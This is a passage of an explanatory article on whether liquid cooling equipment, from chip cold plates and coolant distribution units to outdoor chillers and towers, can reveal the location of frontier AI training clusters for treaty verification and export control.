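# Liquid cooling plant as a sign of AI training clusters

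## What is liquid cooling plant, and why would anyone use it to find AI clusters?

Liquid cooling plant is the equipment that carries heat away from computer chips in a liquid and releases it outdoors. In a data center, a building that houses computers in tall metal racks, the plant runs from metal plates fixed to the chips to fan-driven machines on the roof or in the yard. Most data centers have long cooled their chips with air instead. That began to change in March 2024, when the chip designer Nvidia announced a rack of 72 accelerators that only liquid can cool.

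An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. An AI training cluster is a large group of networked accelerators that together train one model, and a frontier cluster is one that is among the largest of its time. Frontier clusters produce the most capable AI models, so governments and researchers would like to know where they are, but their owners do not always disclose this. Cooling is one of the few things about such a site that an outsider might notice, so people have begun to ask how much they can learn from it.

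### From the chip to the outdoor air

Nearly all the electricity a computer draws turns into heat. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an industry primer on cooling, describes the route this heat takes out of the building.

In an air-cooled hall, heat leaves the chip through a thin layer of heat-conducting material and spreads into a heat sink, a block of metal whose large surface warms the air around it. Fans inside the server blow that air into the room. An air handler or, in newer buildings, a wall of fans then pulls the hot air across a coil full of cold water, and the heat passes into the building's water loop. In the traditional design, the water enters the coil at 7°C and leaves at 13°C, while the servers take in air at 22°C.

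Pumps then send the warmed water to a chiller, which uses refrigeration to cool it further than outside air alone could. Inside the chiller, heat from the water boils a refrigerant, a compressor squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than its surroundings, and a condenser releases the heat. An air-cooled chiller stands outdoors and blows air over its condenser. A water-cooled chiller usually sits indoors and passes its heat to a second loop of water, which runs to a cooling tower. The tower cools that water by evaporating part of it. A dry cooler is a simpler device that blows outside air over a radiator to cool the water, without refrigeration or evaporation. It is enough where the building's cooling water can be warmer than the outside air.

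The sizes matter to anyone looking for this equipment. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, one large cooling tower releases 7 to 8 megawatts (MW) of heat, while the largest air-cooled chillers and dry coolers release about 2 MW each. A site that gives off 100 MW of heat therefore needs about 13 or 14 towers, or about 50 chillers or dry coolers. But some air-cooled halls have none of this outdoor equipment. Microsoft's standard cloud building draws in filtered outside air, moistens it on hot days and blows it out again, and Meta's H-shaped buildings work in much the same way.

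In a hall with direct-to-chip cooling, a cold plate, which is a metal plate with internal channels, replaces the heat sink. Coolant flows through the channels, absorbs heat and carries it through pipes to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps, filters, controls and a heat exchanger. The exchanger transfers the heat to the building's water without mixing the two liquids. One CDU typically handles more than 1 MW and serves several racks. After the CDU, the heat goes to a chiller, a dry cooler or a cooling tower, as it would from an air-cooled hall.

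Some systems combine air and liquid cooling. A liquid-to-air unit uses room air to cool the liquid from a rack, so no building water loop reaches the rack. A rear-door heat exchanger is a water-filled radiator on the back of a rack whose chips still have ordinary heat sinks and fans. Vendors often market it as liquid cooling, though no liquid gets near the chips. The AI company xAI used rear doors along with direct-to-chip cooling at its cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. Using both makes sense because server parts without cold plates still heat the air around them.

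So air-cooled and direct-to-chip halls differ almost entirely in the equipment between the chip and the building's water loop. The cold plates and CDUs that make a plant "liquid cooling" are indoors, where an outside observer can't see them. The observer can see the chillers and towers, but air-cooled halls use those too.

### IT power and PUE

Estimates of a site's size usually start from its IT power, the power that the computing equipment alone draws, without cooling and other overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) links that figure to the power of the whole site:

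$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{total facility power}}{\text{IT power}}$$

A site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 draws 120 MW. PUE is usually an average over time, but working out how much power a site can draw on its hottest day requires a peak value. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the working notes of a research group that catalogs AI data centers, assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless there is better evidence.

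A low PUE does not show that a data center uses liquid cooling. Meta averages 1.08 using outside air. Server fans also count as IT power, so a liquid-cooled server can have a higher PUE than an otherwise identical air-cooled one while using less electricity in total.

### What an observer wants to tell apart

A large building full of computers may hold a frontier training cluster. It may instead hold a smaller training cluster, or accelerators that do inference, which means running finished models for users. It may also be a conventional data center, which runs ordinary cloud, web, storage or business software on general-purpose servers, or it may house a government or university supercomputer used for scientific simulation unrelated to AI.

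Cooling separates some of these better than others. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that one of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks draws over 100 kilowatts, against about 10 for a rack in a data center without AI. The cooling systems of a conventional facility and a modern AI one ought therefore to look different. Supercomputers are harder to tell from AI facilities this way, because some also use liquid cooling. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that for years direct-to-chip cooling was confined to government research machines and Google's own AI hardware.

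Training and inference are even harder to separate, since the same rack can do both, depending only on the software the owner runs. It is also hard to tell who is using a site, because AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic lease computing from Oracle, Amazon and others, often on secret terms. Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal its user. At best, cooling evidence shows that a site could host a large training run.

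The scale that counts as "frontier" also changes over time. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about a million H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 GPU). In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found that one of the largest AI data centers in China had roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee, so even a country's flagship campus can fall far short of the frontier.

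### Who is looking, and why

Much of the interest comes from researchers who design verification for international agreements on AI, meaning ways for each party to check that the others comply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the computing a state declares is doing what the state claims, and that the state has no significant undeclared computing. Sensors on chips and in known buildings can help with the first task, but they are no use in a building that nobody knows about.

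Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, regard this search for hidden capacity as the part of verification most likely to fail. Public sources trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced worldwide to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, but that roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for. Those chips give off heat wherever they run. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, add that the problem would exist without any treaty, since a state that hopes to deter a rival's AI project must first be able to find it.

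Export-control officials instead treat a lack of cooling as a warning sign. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of advanced chips. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tells sellers to be suspicious of a data center that cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling capacity and space to run the chips it is due to receive. If the named building could not keep the chips cool, they may be going to a different one. BIS also wants extra scrutiny of data centers able to run 10 MW or more of such servers, which is about 10,000 H100-equivalents by Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion.

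Some analysts want to count computing capacity, because companies and governments base large decisions on who has how much, and official figures are patchy. Cottier and Bye's Chinese example, the Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, shows how cooling can serve as evidence. Builders began to clear land for the campus's three zones in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts the west and south zones as AI sites because they later acquired "cooling capacity indicative of AI workloads". The north zone did not, and the estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power is based on buildings in the other two. The analysts saw cooling towers there and inferred AI from the amount of heat the buildings could shed, but they could not see any liquid at the chips. Huawei's own documents support the inference, as they describe servers designed mainly for training and running large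 models.

### Where the plant leaves evidence

An outsider can learn about cooling plant from purchase records, permits or imagery, each of which shows a different part of the heat path.

Purchase records can cover cooling equipment all the way to the chip, because someone has to order the cold plates and CDUs. Some of this information becomes public. In March 2026, for instance, PYMNTS's *Google Seeks to Buy Liquid Cooling Technology Amid AI Data Centre Boom* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Google was in talks with Chinese suppliers, including Envicool. News like this links a buyer to a type of equipment but doesn't give the address an observer needs to find a cluster.

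Permits give a site's address, and local authorities commonly require builders to get them for air quality, water and construction. The filings can be very specific. One for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, gives the flow through its cooling towers in gallons per minute. But public permits don't cover every site, because publication rules differ between local governments and far more between countries, and a state hiding a cluster would be unlikely to publish its permits.

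Satellite imagery needs no cooperation from the owner, but it can't show what is inside a building. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes cooling towers as blocks with rows of large round fans and air-cooled chillers as boxes with many small ones. Water-cooled chillers are mostly hidden indoors, as are the CDUs and everything else between the chillers and the chip.

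### Three questions in one

Whether liquid cooling plant identifies a frontier cluster depends partly on whether such a cluster needs it. If some of the largest clusters don't, a site without the plant could still house one. Scher and Thiergart (2024) raised this doubt early in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They wrote that liquid cooling "might be distinct", but noted that some H100s are air-cooled and that other powerful chips might be too.

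The value of liquid cooling plant as a sign also depends on whether only frontier clusters use it. If supercomputers, inference sites and ordinary cloud halls buy the same equipment, then finding it proves little. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of the power that data centers consume goes to work other than AI. With so many other sites, even a modest share of them using liquid cooling would produce a long list of false alarms. How much training clusters need the plant and how rare it is elsewhere together determine the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a site is an AI training cluster than if it is not.

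An outsider also has to be able to observe the plant, and specialists seem to disagree about how easy that is. Scher and Thiergart expect a determined state to hide the difference in cooling without much difficulty, whereas Epoch AI considers the cooling systems of the biggest sites "large and hard to miss". Most of the disagreement comes from the size of site they have in mind. Scher and Thiergart are writing about clusters of about 5,000 chips, drawing some 6 MW each, which a state might scatter across a country and link into one training run. Epoch AI is writing about single sites that draw a gigawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten describe facilities of 100 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 10,000, a building has cooling towers or large chiller plant that look out of place on something so small. At 1,000, it tends to have air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel, and at 100, the whole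 facility fits inside a 12-meter container with no noticeable cooling outside. These thresholds assume that the owner is not trying to hide the facility. An owner who wanted to hide it could even sink the servers in the sea, which Teague and colleagues say removes the need for chillers and towers, though they think a disguised or underground site on land is much more likely.

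## Why do dense accelerator racks need liquid?

A cluster needs liquid cooling only if air cannot practically carry its heat away. That depends mainly on rack density, which is the electrical power, in kilowatts (kW), one rack draws and gives off as heat. A single equation gives the flow of air or water a rack needs.

### The heat balance

A fluid that enters a rack cool and leaves it warm removes heat at the rate

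$$Q = \rho \, c_p \, \dot{V} \, \Delta T$$

Here $Q$ is the heat removed in watts, $\rho$ is the fluid's density, $c_p$ is its specific heat (the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree), $\dot{V}$ is the volume of fluid flowing through each second, and $\Delta T$ is the rise in the fluid's temperature.

A cubic meter of air in a data hall weighs about 1.2 kilograms, and it takes about 1,005 joules to warm a kilogram of air by 1°C. If the air warms by 15°C as it passes through the servers, each cubic meter carries off about 18 kilojoules. A 10 kW rack gives off 10 kilojoules a second, so it needs about 0.55 cubic meters of air a second. A cubic meter of water that warms by only 10°C carries off about 42,000 kilojoules.

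| Rack density | Air needed (15 K rise) | Water needed (10 K rise) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 0.55 m³ per second | 14 liters per minute |
| 40 kW | 2.2 m³ per second | 57 liters per minute |
| 132 kW | 7.3 m³ per second | 190 liters per minute |

Equinix's *Exploring Liquid Cooling for Next-Gen Business Applications* (2023), a post from a company that rents out data center space, likewise puts water's heat capacity by volume at over 3,000 times that of air.

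The 132 kW in the last row is about the full load of the 72-accelerator rack that Nvidia announced in 2024. A rack is roughly 0.6 meters wide and 2 meters tall, so the 7.3 cubic meters of air needed each second to cool it would have to enter the front at an average of 6 meters a second. For a 10 kW rack, the air would enter at under half a meter a second. Ordinary pipes can carry the water needed for 132 kW, which would fill a bathtub about once a minute.

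Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, a guide for buyers of its H100 servers, specifies at least 4.445 cubic meters of air a minute for each kilowatt. This is more than the table shows and implies a temperature rise of about 11 K. At that rate a 40 kW rack needs 3 cubic meters a second, and a 132 kW rack would need almost 10.

According to the equation, a rack of any density will stay cool if enough air goes through it, so the limits on density come from what it takes to move that much air.

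### What goes wrong first with air

In many data halls, cold air rises through perforated tiles in a raised floor, and the airflow through these tiles can be the first limit on cooling. ASHRAE's *Emergence and Expansion of Liquid Cooling in Mainstream Data Centers* (2021), a white paper from the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, puts the airflow of the best tiles at 1,900 cubic feet a minute, or about 0.9 cubic meters a second. By the heat balance, that is enough to remove about 16 kW, so a 132 kW rack would need about eight such tiles. The limit comes from the room rather than from air itself, and builders can get around it with overhead cooling, coolers placed between the racks or rear-door heat exchangers.

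The power used by the servers' own fans is harder to avoid. Airflow through a given server rises in proportion to fan speed, but fan power rises with roughly the cube of the speed, so doubling the airflow takes about eight times the power. According to ASHRAE, fans once used as much as 20% of a server's power. Manufacturers then cut the share to below 2% in many servers by varying the fan speed, but in some denser models it is back at 10 to 20%. In a 50 kW rack of these servers, the fans use at least 5 kW, drawn from the same battery-backed supply as the chips.

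Fan noise rises even faster with speed than power consumption does. Sound power grows with about the fifth power of fan speed, so fans that spin 50% faster are about 9 decibels louder. Data halls already regularly reach 80 decibels, and US health guidelines treat an eight-hour average of 85 as hazardous. Very loud fans also slow hard disks, because the sound shakes the heads off the narrow tracks they are writing.

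The chip itself must also stay below a maximum temperature. Engineers describe the heat sink this requires by its thermal resistance:

$$\Psi = \frac{T_{\text{case}} - T_{\text{fluid}}}{P}$$

A heat sink's thermal resistance is the temperature difference between the chip's case and the air or liquid cooling it, divided by the chip's power, $P$. A lower value means a better heat sink. Suppose a chip's case must stay below 80°C in air at 30°C. Its heat sink needs a thermal resistance of at most 0.125 K per watt at 400 watts, and 0.05 at 1,000 watts. To cool the 1,000-watt chip with air, designers need a bigger heat sink, faster air or colder air.

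Air can cool powerful chips, but it takes up a lot of the rack because bigger heat sinks need taller servers. Server height is measured in rack units (U) of about 44 millimeters. ASHRAE expected 1U and 2U servers to become difficult to cool with air as chips passed 300 watts and approached 400. Nvidia cooled the 700-watt H100 with air by using a taller server, the DGX H100, which holds eight of these GPUs and is 8U tall. In the liquid-cooled rack that followed, a 1U tray holds four GPUs, so 8U of trays holds 32.

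Fans often have to speed up to cool components other than the chip. ASHRAE notes that power supplies and optical connectors at the back of a server have their own temperature limits, and the components in front have already warmed the air that reaches them.

### From the A100 to Vera Rubin

The power of a single accelerator has more than doubled since 2020, and rack power has grown faster. Network World (2026) gives 400 watts for Nvidia's A100 (released in 2020), 700 watts for the H100 and 1,000 watts for the Blackwell-generation B200.

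| System | GPUs in the rack | Rack power | Cooling of the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100, two servers | 16 | 20.4 kW | Air |
| DGX H100, four servers | 32 | 40.8 kW | Air |
| DGX B300, four servers | 32 | about 56 kW | Air |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | about 120 kW | Liquid only |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 135 kW, with peaks up to 155 kW | Liquid only |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | up to 227 kW | Liquid only |

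The H100 rows come from Nvidia's planning guide and the B300 figure from Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, which puts four of the servers in a standard rack. Nvidia's *Hardware* guide to the GB200 lists about 120 kW for that rack. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* datasheet lists 125 to 135 kW in operation for its own version and 132 kW of power supply, which comes from eight 33 kW power shelves, half of them spares. The GB300 figures are Lenovo's, for the rack it builds. Nvidia's design value for sizing power and cooling for Vera Rubin at its highest power setting is 227 kW, but a rack in operation may draw less.

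This growth comes from both more GPUs per rack and more power per GPU. The GB200 rack draws about 2.9 times as much power as four DGX H100 servers. It holds 2.25 times as many GPUs, and power per GPU, including a share of the rack's other equipment, is about 1.3 times as high. So most of the increase that ended air cooling at the top of Nvidia's range came from putting more GPUs in the rack. Between the GB200 and Vera Rubin, the number of GPUs stays at 72, so all the growth comes from power per GPU.

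Customers for Nvidia's Blackwell generation could choose between air and liquid cooling. Server makers sell the B200 and B300 chips in air-cooled boxes of eight GPUs, but the NVL72 racks come only with liquid cooling. In those racks, liquid-cooled plates cover the GPUs and CPUs (the general-purpose processors that direct them), and fans cool most of the rest. Lenovo counts 118 kW of liquid-cooled equipment and 18 kW of air-cooled equipment in the GB300 rack. That 18 kW is more than a whole rack draws in a data center without AI.

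Nvidia's Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, has no air-cooled version. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, lists direct-to-chip cooling as a requirement for both the 72-GPU rack and the eight-GPU server, which draws about 24 kW in just 2U. DataCenterNews reports that Rubin is Nvidia's first AI system without any fans. Some manufacturers still use air for other components. ASUS's *Stay Cool, Scale Fast*, for example, describes an eight-GPU Rubin server with air-cooled CPUs and liquid-cooled GPUs. In Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the head of the cooling company Motivair says liquid became mandatory once the watts per chip passed a certain level. He sells the equipment, but the Rubin product lists support his claim for Nvidia's newest chips.

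Liquid takes heat from a chip much better than air does, so it can be supplied at a higher temperature. Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin rack for coolant that arrives at 45°C, whereas the air entering a DGX H100 must be no warmer than 30°C. In 2021 ASHRAE had instead expected hotter chips to force operators to supply colder and colder water.

### Why designers pack the chips so tightly

Designers put the chips close together, despite the trouble this causes, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so developers split it across many, which swap intermediate results at each step of the calculation. Chips do no useful work while they wait for data. Epoch AI gives this need for rapid communication as the reason AI racks are so dense.

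In the GB200 rack, the GPUs communicate through NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between its chips. Nine trays in the rack hold two switch chips each, and every switch chip has 72 ports, one for each GPU, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. According to Supermicro, each GPU exchanges data over NVLink at 1.8 terabytes a second, or 900 gigabytes a second in each direction. Traffic leaving the rack goes through a network card that carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, a second. A GPU can therefore send data to another in its rack about 18 times as fast as to one in a different rack.

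Passive copper cables at the back of the rack carry the NVLink traffic. Copper is cheap and needs no power, but at NVLink speeds the signal fades within a few meters. Optical fiber reaches much further but needs a powered transceiver at each end, and 72 GPUs with 18 links each would need a great many transceivers. To connect so many chips with copper, Nvidia had to put them all in one rack. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* attributes the GB200's liquid cooling to the amount of computing in each rack and the floor space this saves.

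The distance between racks also matters, though less. Nvidia's H100 design limits the cables of its main network to 50 meters, which restricts how far the operator can spread out the racks.

### Where operators draw the line

*DLC adoption remains slow and steady* (2025), from Uptime Institute, a firm that advises and certifies data centers, reports a survey asking at what rack density air cooling becomes "too costly or inefficient" and direct liquid cooling becomes necessary. At least three quarters of the 786 people who answered chose 20 kW or more, and about four in ten chose 40 kW or more. The answers vary widely, partly because the question concerns cost, which depends on the building and the price of electricity. The respondents also had little to do with frontier clusters. Only 3% of the survey's respondents worked for cloud or hosting providers, while 29% ran their own company's data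 centers.

The lower figure agrees with Nvidia's answers to buyers' questions, which give two DGX H100 servers, or about 20 kW, as the practical maximum for a rack in an ordinary air-cooled room. Three or four servers may be possible in a room built for higher density, and a rear-door heat exchanger also raises the limit. Together with the product range, this suggests that air cooling reaches its limit over a range of rack powers rather than at a single cutoff. It becomes difficult above about 20 kW in ordinary rooms and can handle 40 to 56 kW in purpose-built ones, but Nvidia stopped offering it at 120 kW.

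### What liquid gains where air still works

Within that band an owner can choose air or liquid, so it matters how much the owner gives up by choosing air. *Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compared two servers with eight H100s each, one air-cooled and the other with cold plates on its GPUs and CPUs. Both servers were in rooms at 21 to 22°C and passed their heat to the same chilled water, the air-cooled one through a rear-door heat exchanger.

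The researchers ran a two-hour stress test, fine-tuned five language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and trained three models that analyze video. In the stress test, the liquid-cooled GPUs stayed between 41 and 50°C, while the air-cooled ones ranged from 54 to 72°C. The liquid-cooled GPUs also did 17% more calculations per second. This is probably because an H100 lowers its clock speed as it heats up, but they did not record clock speeds.

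That advantage mostly disappeared in real training. Fine-tuning a language model took between 0.3% and 0.7% less time with liquid cooling. Two of the video models finished training 3% and 5% sooner, but their measured calculation rates differed by less than half a percent. The researchers did not repeat the runs, so differences this small could be chance.

The saving in power was clearer. Averaged over the training jobs, the liquid-cooled server drew about 1 kW less than the air-cooled one's 6.2 kW or so. The GPUs accounted for only about 150 watts of the difference. Most of the rest probably came from the fans, since the liquid-cooled server had four and the air-cooled one eight. The total saving of roughly 16% also fits ASHRAE's figures for fan power in dense servers. The comparison is imperfect because the servers had different CPUs, with rated powers 80 watts apart, and nobody measured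 the power used by the building's pumps and chillers. Latif works for Johnson Controls, which sells data center cooling equipment.

Training on H100s doesn't require liquid cooling, but operators have a large incentive to use it because it saves electricity and floor space. If the power saving held across a cluster of 100,000 H100s, it would come to about 12 MW, before counting any extra power for pumps and chillers.

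### Density rather than training

Nvidia's planning guide shows that an owner can lower rack density by using more floor space. A block of 32 DGX H100 servers draws 326.4 kW in any arrangement. It fills eight racks of 40.8 kW with four servers in each, or 32 racks of 10.2 kW with one in each, which is about the density of ordinary server racks. The chips can run the same training job in either layout, as long as the cables reach.

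Operators can also leave gaps between full racks. Nvidia's *Cooling and Airflow Optimization* gives an example in which a block of servers and its supporting racks gives off 358 kW in a part of the room that can cool only 260 kW. Spacing the server racks one rack's width apart raises the available cooling to 460 kW, because each rack can also use the cooling meant for the empty position beside it. This layout needs more floor space and longer cables.

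The type of work affects cooling much less than the layout does. Nvidia says training tends to need more power per GPU than inference, so a training site runs somewhat hotter. But it advises owners to size rack cooling for the highest power setting regardless of the work. An inference site that buys Vera Rubin racks therefore needs the same cold plates and much the same CDU capacity as a training site. Nvidia also sells a liquid-cooled four-GPU version of Rubin for scientific simulation.

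Engineers were turning to liquid cooling for dense computers long before anyone trained large AI models. ASME, the US society of mechanical engineers, dates liquid cooling in mainframes and supercomputers to the 1960s. According to ASHRAE, ordinary servers came very close to needing it around 2010, but chipmakers then began to spread the same power over several processor cores. That stopped being enough around 2018, when better performance again required more power per chip.

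Owners can still train a large model on air-cooled racks if they accept more floor space and slower links between chips, and some have done so with very large clusters. They can't do this with Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, because each GPU still needs a cold plate even when the GPUs are spread across more racks.

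## Which parts of the plant are specific to accelerators?

A cold plate made for a Rubin GPU is of little use on any other chip, but the chiller outside the same building could also cool a hospital. Outside observers could generally learn more from parts nearer the chip, but those parts are harder to see, with some exceptions. The outdoor equipment, which is the easiest to see, depends more on how warm the owner runs the water than on what the computers do.

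### Cold plates, couplings and manifolds

A cold plate has to press flat against the chip, and its screws have to line up with the holes in the circuit board. Manufacturers therefore design each plate for a particular chip and board, and size its channels for the chip's power. Rahkonen (2025), in *AI and cooling*, warns data center operators to confirm that each type of hardware supports cold plates, whereas almost any server can be cooled with air. So a shipment of GPU cold plates should identify the accelerator quite closely.

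Cold plates also cool components other than accelerators. Supermicro's *Liquid Cooling Components* lists separate plates for GPUs, CPUs and memory modules, and an owner can install the CPU and memory plates in a server with no GPU. According to Rahkonen, operators start to consider liquid cooling at about 300 watts, and the most powerful server CPUs now exceed that.

Quick-disconnect couplings join the hoses and seal when pulled apart, so a technician can remove a server without spilling coolant. Engineers size them for flow, which rises with rack power. Danfoss' *Supercharging AI data centers with next generation NVIDIA MGX technology* lists a different set for each of Nvidia's recent racks. The GB200 rack uses three types, the largest 1 inch across. The GB300 rack uses those three and two more. The largest coupling in the Vera Rubin rack is 2 inches across.

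The coupling is bigger because the rack needs more coolant. nVent's *RackChiller CDU800 Coolant Distribution Unit* specifies 690 liters a minute for five GB200 racks, or 138 for each. Rubin's coolant warms by about 10°C in the rack, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's latest trick for cooling its data center hardware is... hot water?* Munters (2025), a maker of cooling equipment, gives a flow of 1.5 liters a minute per kilowatt for that rise. A 227 kW rack would then need about 340 liters a minute, roughly two and a half times as much as a GB200 rack.

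Anyone who saw the full list of couplings in an order could probably tell which Nvidia rack it was for, but a single coupling size would reveal much less. Some of these couplings follow a standard from the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares hardware designs, and any maker of liquid-cooled servers can use them.

The rack manifold is a pair of vertical pipes at the back of the rack. One delivers cool liquid to the trays and the other collects it once it is warm. Manufacturers size the manifold for the rack's total flow and place an outlet at the height of each tray. *Case Study* (Norton 2025), a talk by an Nvidia engineer, shows 18 computing trays and nine switch trays in the GB200 and GB300 racks. The trays' couplings connect blind, engaging as each tray slides in. At an Nvidia conference in 2025, ServeTheHome found manifolds from eight manufacturers with nearly the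 same dimensions and nozzle positions, because Nvidia's MGX rack standard fixes them (*This is the NVIDIA MGX 44RU Manifold for Liquid Cooling*).

A manifold like this is a clear sign of an Nvidia-style rack, but it doesn't identify the chip. Nvidia designed MGX to last for several generations and gave the rack and tray design to OCP. Norton describes a plan to let other companies' accelerators into the same racks. The manifold is an exception to the rule that parts farther from the chip are less distinctive, since it is more distinctive than any one of a tray's couplings, which are closer to the chip.

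### Coolant distribution units

CDUs come in three broad sizes. The smallest slide into a rack and cool only that rack. In-row units are cabinets that stand among the racks or along a wall and cool several racks. Facility-scale units cool a whole hall or a large part of one. Trane Technologies (2026) sells a facility-scale unit that can be expanded from 2.5 to 10 MW by adding modules, each of which pumps up to 3,600 liters a minute.

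A CDU's capacity depends partly on its approach temperature, which is how much warmer the coolant going to the racks is than the incoming building water. A smaller approach requires a bigger or better heat exchanger. The figures below come from Vertiv's product documents, Motivair's *Coolant Distribution Units*, CoolIT Systems' *CHx2000 CDU* and Kabbani's *Project Deschutes* (2025), a presentation of Google's design.

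| CDU | Capacity | Approach | Coolant flow to the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivair MCDU-4U (in-rack) | 74 kW | 4°C | 76 liters per minute |
| Vertiv CoolChip 600 | 600 kW | 4°C | not listed |
| Vertiv CoolChip 1350 | 1,350 kW | 4°C | not listed |
| Motivair MCDU-50 | 1,516 kW | 4°C | 1,290 liters per minute |
| CoolIT CHx2000 | 2,000 kW | 5°C | 2,400 liters per minute |
| Google Deschutes | 2,000 kW | 3°C | 1,890 liters per minute |
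| Vertiv CoolChip 2300 | 2,300 kW | 4°C | not listed |
| Motivair MCDU-70 | 2,500 kW | 4°C | 3,750 liters per minute |

The Motivair rows are based on building water at 41°C and coolant supplied at 45°C, but Motivair's units can supply coolant as cold as 13°C. Vertiv's units accept building water as warm as 45°C, and CoolIT also designed the CHx2000 for warm water.

These capacities depend on how much the coolant warms in the racks. Motivair gives four ratings for each model, and those for the MCDU-50 range from 477 kW for a 5.6°C rise to 1,719 kW for a 20°C rise. The flow is the same at both ratings, so capacity grows by the same factor as the temperature rise, about 3.6. Anyone estimating a site's IT power from the number of CDUs it bought would also need to know the temperature rise, or the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three.

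Many CDU buyers have no accelerators. CoolIT Systems advertises the CHx2000 for up to 12 GB200 racks or up to 74 "enterprise" racks, which works out at about 27 kW per enterprise rack. Vertiv markets its two smaller units to enterprises and only the largest for multi-pod campuses. IBM's *Cooling distribution unit suppliers* lists units of 120 and 150 kW for rear-door heat exchangers. Motivair built the most specialized units in its brochure, custom CDUs that communicate directly with the computer they cool, for US government supercomputers.

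A CDU also doesn't have to match one generation of accelerator. CoolIT Systems' *CoolIT CHx 2000* gives the same limit of 12 racks for the GB300 and the GB200. The unit could also cool Vera Rubin racks, but only about seven, because each needs 340 liters a minute and the unit supplies 2,400.

Google aimed for this flexibility in its Deschutes design. Kabbani, a Google engineer, calls it "fungibility", meaning the company can use one CDU across various AI systems. The unit is about 1.7 meters wide and 2.3 meters tall, and weighs 3.1 metric tons when full. It accepts water or PG25, which is water with 25% propylene glycol. Google released the specification through OCP so that any manufacturer could build it, and Nidec's *Coolant Distribution Unit* lists a version with the same capacity, flow and approach.

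The most unusual feature of Google's Deschutes CDU is its pressure. It can push coolant through the racks at 80 to 90 pounds per square inch, compared with 38 for Motivair's largest unit, and uses 74 kW to do so. Google intends it for future high-power chips as well as current ones, and the extra pressure would let designers use cold plates with narrower channels. A large order for CDUs with this much pressure would be better evidence of dense accelerators than an order for CDUs in general.

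A liquid-to-air unit lets an owner cool chips with liquid without changing the type of plant outdoors, so the outdoor plant doesn't indicate whether the chips are liquid-cooled. The unit is often a sidecar, a cabinet beside the rack that releases the heat into the room for the existing air conditioning to remove. Rahkonen gives 40 to 70 kW as the usual range for a rack cooled this way. Google Cloud says its Brazos system handles 60 kW per rack and fits into any older hall with enough power and ordinary air handling.

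### The pipes between

Secondary piping carries coolant from the CDUs to the racks and back. The heat and the coolant's temperature rise determine the flow, and therefore the pipe diameter, regardless of who made the chip. Vertiv's three CDUs have connections of 2.5, 4 and 6 inches.

The coolant has to be much cleaner than the building's water because the channels in a cold plate are narrow. Vertiv filters the coolant to 25 or 50 microns and the building's water only to 500. Stainless steel pipe helps keep the coolant clean, but it isn't unique to data centers. Dairies and drug factories also use the same type of "sanitary" flange as Vertiv's CDUs.

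In the transcript *Barclays Industrial Select Conference* (2026), Trane Technologies chief executive Dave Regnery says that a customer who uses deionized water and stainless steel piping will probably need fewer CDUs. A low CDU count is therefore weak evidence that a hall has little liquid cooling.

### Chillers, towers and dry coolers

Engineers size heat-rejection equipment according to the total heat, the local climate and the water temperature the building needs. The type of chip affects the sizing only by changing the total heat or the required water temperature.

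Ordinary data centers also use air-cooled chillers. In a 2025 Uptime Institute survey, 35% of 400 respondents said their data center released its heat outdoors mainly through air-cooled chillers, and no other system exceeded 22%. Few of these chillers can be serving frontier clusters. 75% of respondents to another question in the survey said their organization used perimeter air cooling, in which units at the edge of the room blow cold air towards the racks. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, rooftop air-cooled chillers are common among companies such as NTT and Digital Realty, which rent space to many kinds of customers.

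Other large buildings also buy chillers. Regnery reported strong orders at the end of 2025 from universities, healthcare and industry as well as from data centers. Offices and factories use cooling towers too, and many industrial plants have dry coolers. A chiller is a sign of AI only if the building has far more cooling than it would otherwise need.

### How supply temperature changes the outdoor plant

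Water leaves a dry cooler several degrees warmer than the outside air, and the CDU's approach adds a few degrees more. The warmest outdoor air in which dry coolers can do the job alone is therefore

$$T_{\text{outdoor}} = T_{\text{supply}} - A_{\text{CDU}} - A_{\text{cooler}}$$

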